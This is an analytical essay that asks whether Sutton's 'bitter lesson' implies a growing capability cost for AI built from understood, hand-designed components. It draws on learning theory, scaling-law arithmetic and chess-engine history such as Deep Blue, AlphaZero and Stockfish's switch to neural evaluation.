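# The bitter lesson as evidence about the cost of hand-designed, understood components

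## What the bitter lesson claims and what it is asked to show

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research. He concluded that general methods that use ever more computation eventually beat systems that people build from their own knowledge of a task, and by a large margin. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted the systems built from human knowledge to win. They had put what they knew about chess or speech into their programs, and in the long run it did not help.

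Sutton's essay is about performance, and he does not discuss whether people can understand the winning systems. Other writers have drawn a conclusion about that, because people could understand how many of the losing systems worked but understand very little of how today's large neural networks work. If performance and understanding really do trade off in this way, anyone who wants AI made of parts that people design and understand will have to accept less capability. How much less, and whether the history of AI is any guide to the amount, is a narrower question than the one Sutton asked.

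### Sutton's argument

Sutton favours two methods, search and learning. A search program works through many possible courses of action, follows each to its consequences and picks the one that comes out best, as a chess program does when it looks several moves ahead. A learning program starts with adjustable settings and changes them in the light of examples or results. Either procedure can serve many different tasks, and either improves with more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. (Researchers usually count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single sums or multiplications of decimal numbers.)

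Older learning programs worked on features, which are properties of the raw data that a person had judged informative, such as the edges in a photograph. The program learned only how much weight to give each feature. A neural network also learns the features themselves. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. A training program repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The early layers learn to respond to edges or speech sounds without anyone specifying them.

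Sutton's argument rests on the broader trend behind Moore's law, the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. If the cost halves every two years (a round figure, for illustration), a fixed budget buys 32 times as much compute after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. Most research projects end long before that, so compute looks fixed to the researchers, and the obvious way to improve their program is to build in something they know. The larger gain comes from the extra compute that becomes available just after they finish.

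He boils the history down to four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

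Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Few people would dispute that researchers build in knowledge, or that it helps at first. The contentious claim is that progress then plateaus, and Sutton gives several reasons for it. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for methods that scale, and they grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Human knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less suited to general methods. Finally, Sutton thinks the world's complexity is endless, so any simple account of space, objects or symmetry that a designer builds in will fall short. He therefore advises building in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture this complexity, and leaving out the findings themselves.

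That still leaves people with plenty to design. Sutton observes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution is an inductive bias, meaning an assumption about the task that the designer builds in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks stressed that convolution is built in when he replied to Sutton within the week. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He also said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, though they have in practice.

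The lesson is now close to conventional wisdom. Scholars have cited the essay hundreds of times, and the Sequoia Capital host told Sutton that "the bitter lesson" may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings. Later authors tend to restate the lesson more bluntly than he did. In Michael Nielsen's version, building expert knowledge into AI is seductive but repeatedly loses to brute-force computation. Scott Reed and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2022 that generic models which make better use of computation have tended to eventually overtake specialised ones. Their claim is about specialisation, whereas Sutton's is about human knowledge. Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, separates two readings of the lesson in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically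 lost to those relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's text supports only the soft reading.

Rogers also asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text that people wrote, and she argues that they work because of the scale of that human data as well as the computation. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called these models an unclear case of the lesson for much the same reason, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. This dispute matters less for the question of understood components, because nobody chose the weights that the network formed from the human-written text. A hand-designed component is one whose content people chose and wrote as part of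 the system, such as a rule, a feature or a step in a workflow.

### Hand-designed, task-specific, understood

Sutton conflates three distinctions. The first is whether people wrote a component's content or a program learned it. The second is whether the component serves one task or many. The third is whether people understand it, which here means that a competent person can explain and predict how it works, regardless of who or what designed it. A component can be handwritten, specific to one task, or understood without having the other two properties. The three are easy to conflate because they occurred together in systems such as a 1970s speech recogniser full of rules about phonemes and the vocal tract. People wrote those rules by hand, the rules were useful only for speech, and a phonetician could understand them.

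Alpha-beta search is a general method that improves with more compute, and people understand it thoroughly. It was the core of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The program looks ahead on the assumption that each side will play its best reply, and it skips any line that cannot change the decision. For example, if one move guarantees a score of 5 and the opponent has a reply to another move that holds the score to 3, the program can ignore the opponent's other replies to that second move, because it is now worth 3 at most. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking six half-moves ahead means roughly 1.8 billion final positions. Alpha-beta reaches the same score after examining about 86,000 of them if it happens to try the best moves first. The method works for any game in which two players alternate with everything in view and one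 player's gain is the other's loss, and a student can prove that it gives the same result as an exhaustive search.

Understanding a procedure does not let people check its individual results. Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, points out that many planning programs look so far ahead that their inferences are too complex for people to verify. A chess player may know exactly how alpha-beta search works and still be unable to explain one of the program's moves.

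XCON shows the opposite mismatch. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used this program in the 1980s to work out how to assemble the computer system each customer had ordered. People wrote its knowledge as if-then rules. One of them, roughly, assigned a certain type of disk drive to two controllers whenever two suitable controllers were free. Any DEC engineer could follow that rule, but *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) gives a total of 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, and that the project split the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and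 MacGregor, 1991) calls the maintenance problem a nightmare and traces much of it to rule writers not clearly specifying what each rule was for, which made rules hard to understand and modify.

XCON performed satisfactorily throughout, and a team of specialists could presumably explain all of it between them. But if understanding a system means that one competent person can explain and predict the whole, then nobody may understand a rule base of this size, even though people designed all of it by hand and each rule is legible on its own.

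A learned system also need not be general. A network that learns Go by playing against itself can only play Go, even though no one wrote down its knowledge of the game. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that a system that concentrates on a narrow task can typically gain more than one that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks. They still accept the bitter lesson, because a system can specialise in a domain without anyone writing down knowledge of that domain. Some learned components are also readable. For example, a program can fit a short decision tree to hospital records, splitting patients first by age and then by blood pressure, and a nurse could apply the tree by hand.

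Sutton's own ideal system would be only partly hand-designed and understood. At a 2026 lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he imagined an AI whose core architecture would fit in about five pages of code. He told Patel that the AI of the future would be designed intelligence and that people would understand how it works. The five pages would be hand-designed, general and understood, but people might not understand what the running program learned, given Sutton's view that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex".

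### Legibility cost

Legibility cost is what a developer gives up by requiring understood components. It can take the form of lost performance at equal compute, or of extra compute at equal performance. Write E(C) for the error a method makes when it has compute C, and C(e) for the compute it needs to bring its error down to e. Then, for the best method available and the best method made of understood components:

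- performance gap at compute C = E_understood(C) − E_best(C)
- compute multiplier at error e = C_understood(e) / C_best(e)

In an invented example, an opaque network misreads 8% of handwritten digits after a day's training. An understandable model misreads 10% after a day on the same machine and needs five days to get down to 8%. The legibility cost is two percentage points of error at equal compute, or a multiplier of 5 on compute at equal error. Neither figure can be worked out from the other. Where extra compute brings only slow improvement, a small gap in error can go with a very large multiplier. If the understandable model levels off at 9%, no amount of compute will get it to 8%, so the multiplier is infinite even though the gap at that point is one percentage point. In these terms, Sutton's plateau is a prediction that the multiplier for built-in knowledge grows without limit as the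 target performance rises.

Measuring how much performance is lost by using understood components requires two systems, trained for the same task on the same data, that differ in whether people understand their parts. Such pairs are rare in the historical record, where the later system usually had more compute and data than the one it displaced and drew on years of other people's ideas. Researchers can run controlled experiments that hold compute fixed and train a model with and without some piece of built-in structure, but these measure the effect of human design rather than of understanding. The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from training a deliberately understandable model alongside an ordinary one. Bansal wrote that interpretable methods "may not perform as well" as deep networks, without estimating the difference. The alternative he describes is to keep the best-performing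 system and map its behaviour onto a simpler explanatory model. This preserves performance, but the explanation differs from how the system actually works, so the system's components are still not understood.

### The inference and its premises

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, took the step from performance to understanding in a forum post that he signed with his username, So8res (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He grants that the bitter lesson leaves room to learn how AI systems solve problems internally. But he takes it to suggest that the fastest path to more powerful systems will go on being one that sheds little light on how they work. Spelled out as an argument about cost, the reasoning needs three premises:

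1. Systems built on human knowledge of the task lost to general methods that used more compute.
2. What made those systems lose is what made them understandable.
3. The same will hold for future systems.

If all three are true, AI made of understood components will be expensive, and increasingly so.

Premise 1, that the knowledge-based systems lost, is a historical claim about chess, Go, speech, vision and language programs. Statistical studies are also relevant because they estimate how much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms.

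The weak point in the argument is premise 2, the claim that understandability caused the losses. A hand-written phoneme rule was human-made, rigid, tied to one task and readable, so its defeat does not show which property was responsible. If the cause was rigidity, meaning content that cannot improve as data and compute grow, then an understood method that scales, such as alpha-beta, does not have the same problem. Most of Sutton's reasons have nothing to do with readability. The demands on researchers' time and their attachment to their methods would make a project fail whether or not anyone could read the code. Only his point about the endless complexity of the world gives some support to premise 2, because if the right content is that complex, then content simple enough for a person to hold in mind must be wrong somewhere. Theory can clarify which of these mechanisms would matter, and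 controlled comparisons can isolate the effect of built-in structure, but direct measurements of understandable models come closest to testing the premise.

The relevant evidence for the forecast (premise 3) is theory about whether the conditions behind the pattern will last, and the record of whether engineers are still replacing hand-built parts in systems in use or keeping them. Sutton does not insist on the forecast. Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once there were AI researchers whose numbers grew as fast as compute and who could therefore build elaborate solutions by hand. Sutton doubted that the scenario made sense, but he also called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of seventy years that need not apply to the next seventy. Patel's question challenges the basis of the 2019 argument, which is that compute keeps getting cheaper while researchers'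 time does not.

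## Theory: why built-in knowledge might cost more as compute grows

Sutton claims that systems with built-in knowledge eventually plateau. Learning theory gives conditions under which such a system starts ahead of a general method and then levels off, and other conditions under which it keeps or even extends its lead.

### True and false assumptions

A learning program picks one function from those its design can represent, and built-in structure removes some of these candidates before training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as an ordinary neural network in which the designer has deleted many weights and forced many others to be equal. With fewer candidates, the program needs fewer training examples to rule out the bad ones.

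When a built-in assumption is true, theorists can calculate exactly how much training data it saves in simple settings. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied a method that predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples. They considered problems where the right answer stays the same under a fixed set of transformations, such as the four quarter turns of a square image. They proved that building in this fact helps as much as multiplying the number of training examples by the number of transformations. A microscope image of a cell has no right way up, so each training image would count as four.

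A false assumption built into a model limits its accuracy. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a digit classifier designed to give an image the same label when it is turned upside down. That is harmless for 0 and 8 but wrong for 6 and 9. The classifier makes the fewest errors by giving each group of images it must treat alike the group's most common label, but it still gets the rest of the group wrong. In an idealised collection where all ten digits are equally common and every upside-down 6 is also a 9, sixes and nines make up a fifth of the images. The classifier must get at least half of those wrong, so its error cannot fall below 10%. More compute does not help, because this limit holds however flexible the model is in other respects.

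### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner can't avoid the risk by assuming nothing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and guesses each time, from the mornings before, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any rule for guessing makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, so averaged over the eight it is wrong half the time. "Always guess tasty", for example, is right every time if all three bowls are good and wrong every time if all three are bad. A cleverer rule only changes which histories it does well in.

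David Wolpert's general theorem has the same form. Averaged with equal weight over all possible problems, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their training data. Under equal weighting, past examples carry no information about new ones, so the theorem describes a world where learning is impossible. It therefore does not prove that each problem needs its own specially designed learner, though people often cite it as proof of this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) writes that the theorems are not an argument for equal weighting, and concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on.

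Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a mild assumption, that simple patterns are more likely, fits a great many real problems. Almost all the datasets that the theorem averages over are patternless, whereas a short program can reproduce much of the structure in real ones. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. The researchers reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, gave them to networks designed for vision, and proved that the networks would predict new cases better than chance. A preference for simplicity is still an assumption about the world, as Wolpert would point out, but it is a general one, and the theorem does not require anyone to build in knowledge of a particular subject such as airlines.

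### Error as a function of compute

A scaling law makes it possible to follow true and false assumptions as compute grows. The usual form is

L(C) = E + F·C^(−g)

where L is the error, C is compute, E is the error that never goes away, F sets the size of the removable error, and g is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the removable error shrinks. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits this form to its training runs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) splits the shrinking part into one term for model size and one for the amount of training text, and interprets E as the unpredictability of the text itself. When two methods face the same task, E can also include error that a false assumption makes permanent.

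Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the removable error takes 2^(1/g) times the compute, which is a factor of 4 when g = 0.5. Real exponents can be much smaller. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports about 0.052 for the language models of the time, in a formula without a floor. With that exponent, halving the error takes roughly 600,000 times the compute. The invented examples below mostly use 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy.

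**A false assumption adds error that more compute can't remove.** Suppose a hand-built system has error 0.20 + C^(−0.5) and a general method has error 0.05 + 3C^(−0.5), where C is compute. The task has an unavoidable error of 0.05, and the false assumption adds 0.15 to the hand-built system's error. The hand-built system has only a third as much removable error at any level of compute, so it does better at first. At C = 100, its error is 0.30, against 0.35 for the general method. The two are equal near C = 178, and the general method is better at every higher level of compute. At C = 10,000, the hand-built system's error is 0.21, against 0.08 for the general method.

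The compute each method needs to reach a given error shows how quickly the cost of the false assumption grows:

| Target error | Compute, hand-built | Compute, general | Multiplier for hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 144 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 225 | 1.8 |
| 0.21 | 10,000 | 352 | 28 |
| 0.201 | 1,000,000 | 395 | about 2,500 |
| 0.20 | out of reach | 400 | infinite |

This example puts numbers on the plateau Sutton describes. It also helps with Nielsen's complaint that "ultimately" in Sutton's essay could mean five years or a hundred. If the price of compute halves every two years, a project with a fixed budget that starts at C = 100 reaches the crossing in about 20 months. If the general method had started with F = 30 instead of 3, the crossing would be near C = 37,000, about 17 years away. The false assumption eventually loses in both cases, but in the second a researcher could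 be right to use it for half a career.

**A true assumption can give a constant advantage.** Suppose the hand-built system has error C^(−0.5) and the general method has error 2C^(−0.5), where C is compute. The general method then needs 4 times the compute at every level of error. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's four quarter turns would produce a fourfold advantage of this kind if compute rises in proportion to the number of examples. The general method can seem to be catching up, because the gap in error shrinks from 0.1 at C = 100 to 0.01 at C = 10,000. Comparing systems from different years can also mislead. If the price of compute halves every two years, the general method reaches any given error four years later on the same budget, so a general system from this year would beat a hand-built one from six years ago even though the hand-built approach is still better.

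The advantage in compute depends heavily on the exponent g. Making up for twice the removable error takes 4 times as much compute when g is 0.5, but about a million times as much when g is 0.05.

**A true assumption can improve the exponent.** Suppose the hand-built system has error C^(−0.6) and the general method has error C^(−0.5), where C is compute. The general method then needs 10 times the compute to match a hand-built system trained with C = 10^5, and 100 times to match one trained with C = 10^10. The advantage of the built-in knowledge grows with compute, which is the opposite of the bitter lesson. The hand-built system might still do worse at first, because structured networks often need more calculation per step. If its error were 2C^(−0.6), it would trail until C = 1,024 and lead from then on.

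A built-in assumption can improve the exponent when it reduces the number of independent quantities the learner must handle. Zhao and Ren show this for molecules. Three numbers give a molecule's position and three more give its orientation, and none of the six affects its internal energy. In their model, the exponent for error against model size is inversely proportional to the number of quantities. Removing these six doubles the exponent for a molecule with four atoms, which has 12 coordinates, but raises it by only about 2% for one with a hundred atoms, which has 300. They add that a learner that discovers the symmetry can exploit it too. If it does, its curve should eventually become as steep as the hand-built one, and the only remaining difference is the resources it used to discover the symmetry.

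It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports exponents that improve with built-in symmetry. However, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of open problems, notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture, and that theory only partly explains why.

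If the bitter lesson is read as a claim about which method ends up with lower error at equal compute, it therefore holds only when the built-in assumption is false. Sutton's point about the world's endless complexity implies that built-in assumptions, including symmetries, are nearly always false. This is plausible for a theory of what makes a photograph look like a cat, but it is hard to see how it applies to the fact that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged.

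### Preferences instead of prohibitions

Even a false assumption need not raise the floor if the designer builds it in as a preference, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. Training then penalises solutions that depart from the assumption but doesn't forbid them, so the network will still depart from it given enough contrary evidence. In Wilson's simplest example, fitting curves to points, he used a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grew with the order of each term. It did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, on small and large datasets. He also describes networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry, which often matched strictly symmetric networks when the symmetry was exact and did significantly better when it was approximate or absent.

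If this works generally, a designer can have most of the early saving without the permanent loss. It also suggests that the plateau comes from how rigid the built-in knowledge is, rather than from the fact that people wrote it, since a person wrote the penalty on the polynomial's higher terms just as a person would have written the rule "use only a quadratic". The approach still requires a network flexible enough to represent the right answer and a way to express the preference as a penalty. A symmetry is much easier to express this way than a phonetician's knowledge of consonants.

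### Brooks and the total cost

All of these curves count only compute. Brooks objects to this in *A Better Lesson*, his 2019 reply to Sutton. He argues that successful learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, which people have moved to designing the network's architecture and training procedure and to collecting and labeling the data.

Brooks gives colour as an example. People know that stop signs are red under any lighting, but the colour a camera records varies in complicated ways, and Brooks cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. An engineer could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or people could collect and label enough images for the network to learn the correction. Brooks thinks the second approach builds in just as much knowledge, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to leave that work out. His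 better lesson is to compare the total cost of each solution, including energy and money as well as human work. He complains that training costs already exclude most universities.

The best answer to Brooks is that ingenuity put into a general method can be reused. In an invented example, a hand-built system takes 10 person-years of work for each task, while a general method takes 100 person-years once and then 1 more for each task. The general method takes less total work from the twelfth task onwards. If adapting it takes 8 person-years per task, it breaks even only at the fiftieth, and if adapting it takes 10 or more, it never does. The dispute is therefore about how much task-specific work remains once the general method exists.

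The history that Goldblum and colleagues recount suggests that little task-specific design remains. Researchers once hand-crafted a separate technique for each task, such as describing the shapes in images or finding topics in documents. Convolutional and recurrent networks replaced those techniques, and a single architecture, the transformer, now handles all the tasks that Goldblum and colleagues list.

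In *The Illusion of Replacement*, however, Rezaee (2026) reviews 186 papers to assess whether language models can replace networks specialised for data such as tables, graphs and proteins. Rezaee finds no general replacement and concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated", which is close to Brooks's wording. Researchers in protein modelling, chemistry and tabular data each tried feeding their data to a model as text, found this inadequate, and added back a component that represents the structure directly. In time-series forecasting, one team removed the language model from three well-known systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better.

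Rezaee screened the review's papers alone. Describing a molecule in words is also a harsh test of generality, since a general network can learn from the raw data too. The review discusses TabPFN, a network that gets its assumptions mainly from training on huge numbers of artificial tables and also works for forecasting with little extra engineering. The reuse answer therefore seems right for text and images, but only partly right for data with an exact structure that text does not capture well.

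Brooks's point about the labour in the data has stronger support now than it did in 2019. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated that paying people to write the training data of 64 large language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. But this is a replacement cost, which developers have mostly not paid. People wrote the text for their own reasons, and the same text serves every task the model performs. Whether to include this cost in the total depends on whether we want to know what society has put in or what the next system will cost to build.

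The accounting also obscures a difference between built-in rules and labelled data. A built-in rule that stop signs are red raises E because it limits what the network can represent, and it fails on a sign that has faded to pink. Labelled images of stop signs might take the same labour, but they do not limit the network or raise E, and someone can correct or add to them later.

Counting total cost can also weaken Brooks's argument. If a true assumption gives a hand-built system a constant fourfold advantage, that system is better at equal compute, but a company may still prefer to buy four times the compute if that costs less than paying experts to find the assumption. Each fall in the price of compute makes buying it more attractive. Brooks points out that Moore's law is slowing down, which keeps the experts competitive for longer. The slowdown would also delay the crossing in the false-assumption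 example, but would not prevent it.

### When is the knowledge good enough?

In a comment that Nielsen quotes, Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain "is weak or hard to express mathematically". His counterexamples are particle physics, molecular simulation, protein folding and computer graphics, where he credits rapid progress to combining machine learning with knowledge such as symmetries.

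The condition fits the curves well. Knowledge that people can state exactly, and know to be true, does not change the floor. When knowledge is vague, a programmer has to write down an approximation, which will be false in some cases. A single domain may contain both kinds of knowledge, though. The rules of chess are exact, but Deep Blue's designers also had to put numbers on rules of thumb, such as the value of a rook on an open file.

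Rezende's condition does not show how large the advantage will be, or whether it is worth having. One of his examples, DeepMind's protein structure predictor AlphaFold 2, has since become less clear. AlphaFold 2 had geometric machinery for handling rotations, but Zhao and Ren note that the part of AlphaFold 3 that generates structures works directly on atom coordinates without it. The two versions differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not measure how much the symmetry helped. It does show that engineers may choose to leave out knowledge even when it is exactly true.

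### The missing step

The formula has no term for understanding, so E, F and g stay the same whether or not anyone can explain how the system works. The error L measures performance on a chosen test. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a blog reply to Sutton and Brooks, argues that much of their disagreement comes from confusing the test with the goal. According to the post, chess became a test of machine intelligence because researchers believed a program would have to play as people do to win.

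A system can also have built-in structure without being understood. An equivariant network is built to guarantee that when its input rotates or moves, its output rotates or moves with it. People understand this guarantee, but the millions of weights the network learns can be as opaque as those of any other network. The example most favourable to human design, in which a true symmetry improves the exponent, might therefore involve a system that nobody understands.

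Requiring that people understand the system would also restrict it. Suppose a hospital insists on a decision tree with at most ten questions. If an accurate tree of that size exists, the requirement does not raise the lowest achievable error and may even reduce the data needed. If none exists, the requirement does raise that error, as with the digit reader that cannot tell a 6 from a 9. The second case must be the usual one for the bitter lesson to imply that requiring understandable systems sacrifices more accuracy as compute grows. Sutton's point about complexity suggests that the second case is usual, but the theorems only describe what follows if he is right.

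## Historical cases: chess and Go

Chess and Go are the first two cases in Sutton's essay. Programs that play them are easy to study one part at a time because they have two main parts. The search works out which positions could arise from the current one, and the evaluation estimates how good each one is. Engineers can replace one part, keep the other, and play the old and new versions against each other thousands of times. They measure the difference in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win.

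### Deep Blue

Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to "massive, deep search". The machine examined about 200 million positions per second on 480 custom-built chips. But it judged those positions by roughly 8,000 features, as Nielsen points out, and many of these came from expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

One feature of Deep Blue dealt with rooks. A rook is worth more when it can move freely along its file, the column of squares it stands on. A pawn on the file normally blocks the rook, but if the pawn can capture an enemy pawn, it may move to the next file and clear the path. Deep Blue's designers called such a pawn "levering" and gave the rook about half the credit it would get for an unblocked file. Three of them, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, wrote in a passage Nielsen quotes that this feature was critical in the second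 game of the 1997 match.

Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, described the speed of the chips as important but secondary. The team could have built a much faster chip but judged it too risky with so little time before the match.

Deep Blue's success supports Sutton's claim that search beats attempts to do without it, but it doesn't show that the chess knowledge was unnecessary, since Kasparov never played a version without the 8,000 features. Nielsen guesses that a self-taught program would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence for this. Learning played little part in Deep Blue. People designed both its search and its evaluation, and they could explain both, at least feature by feature. Sutton's first example of the bitter lesson is therefore a system made almost entirely of understood components.

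### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Twenty years later the best chess engines still worked much as Deep Blue had. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one of them, the open-source engine Stockfish, which evaluated positions with a weighted sum of handwritten features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and piece mobility. Because the evaluation was a sum, anyone could see how much each feature contributed to a score. In an invented example, an extra pawn might add 1.0, an exposed king subtract 0.4 and a pair of bishops add 0.3, for a total of 0.9.

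Stockfish used alpha-beta search with many added rules for skipping unpromising lines. One of these, null-move pruning, assumes that passing the turn would be worse than making a good move. That is nearly always true in chess, but in some positions every move does damage, so the programmers added simple tests to detect these positions.

Silver and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, built AlphaZero without any of this chess knowledge. It has a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The network starts with random weights and learns by self-play, which means that the program plays both sides of every game:

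1. The program chooses each move by searching ahead, using the network's outputs to guide the search.
2. When the game ends, the rules give the result, which is +1, 0 or −1.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the estimated results move closer to the real one and the move probabilities move closer to the search's choices.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network can keep learning from it. People supplied the rules, a way of encoding the board and moves, the network's convolutional architecture and the search procedure. DeepMind used the same settings for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, except for the amount of random noise that made the program try new moves. But it trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

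In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo. It examined 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. The two programs did not have equal compute. AlphaZero played on four of Google's specialised AI chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, and DeepMind had used 5,000 chips to generate the training games.

The handwritten approach also kept improving after this defeat. The Stockfish developers rated version 11, the last with only a handwritten evaluation, 150 Elo above the version that lost to AlphaZero. That is more than AlphaZero's winning margin, although ratings from different matches are not strictly comparable. By then volunteers had built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, and it was close to Stockfish in strength. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com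 Computer Chess Championship* reports the result of one final in 2020. Stockfish won that summer's final of the other main tournament, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), by 53.5 to 46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Nearly three years after AlphaZero, the handwritten approach had still not reached an obvious plateau.

### A network inside a hand-designed search

A change within Stockfish itself displaced the handwritten evaluation. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could also evaluate positions, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes. The network took little compute to run because a chess move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program could update part of the calculation and keep the rest. The alpha-beta search stayed in place and used the network's scores.

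In a test of 60,000 games, the version of Stockfish with the network was 93 Elo stronger than the version with the handwritten evaluation. In 40,000 slower games on eight threads, it was 89 Elo stronger. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network roughly halved the number of positions searched per second. Both versions had the same time on the clock, so the Elo gains already account for the slower search.

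Few historical comparisons come closer to measuring how much strength is lost by keeping a component readable. The search and the machine were the same, and the main difference was whether people could read the evaluation. At equal playing time, the readable evaluation was about 90 Elo weaker. The only estimate of the compute multiplier is informal. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, thought that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to close a gap of about 120 Elo with its successor.

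By 2023 the gap between the handwritten evaluation and the network had grown to about 250 Elo, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. If Kaufman was right and each doubling of speed kept adding the same number of points, the handwritten evaluation would have needed 10 to 18 times the speed to catch up. This looks like the growing multiplier that Sutton's argument predicts, but part of the growth reflects where the developers put their effort, since they froze the handwritten evaluation in 2020 and kept improving the network. The figures also exclude the compute used to train the network.

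Stockfish's developers deleted its handwritten evaluation on 11 July 2023. It made up about a quarter of the engine's code, and in their note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they call it probably the best of its class. By then the engine used it only in nearly decided positions, where its speed mattered more than its inaccuracy. Removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each. The developers had also hoped to draw further inputs for the network from the old code, but this did not happen.

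A weaker handwritten evaluation leaves more for a network to gain. In the thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), the hobbyist Eetu Rantala reported that his engine Ratsu gained 331 Elo when he replaced its handwritten evaluation with a network. Part of that gain may therefore reflect the limits of what one person could write, rather than the limits of understood components in general.

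Some players regretted the change. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user argued that the old terms corresponded to the positional factors identified by Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, and that a player could find interesting patterns by comparing the classical evaluation with the network's. The network gives a more accurate score but does not divide it into named terms.

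Hand-designed knowledge has since returned to Stockfish as inputs to its neural network. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that record which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 followed in September, adding inputs for pairs of pawns and removing some redundant threat inputs. The releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo respectively, but they included many other changes, so it is unknown how much the inputs contributed. People chose these inputs, and the network learned how to use them. Much of its training data now comes from Leela, whose networks scored the hundreds of billions of positions used for Stockfish 19. Stockfish therefore benefits from the computation that went into Leela's self-play, though it doesn't play the way Leela does.

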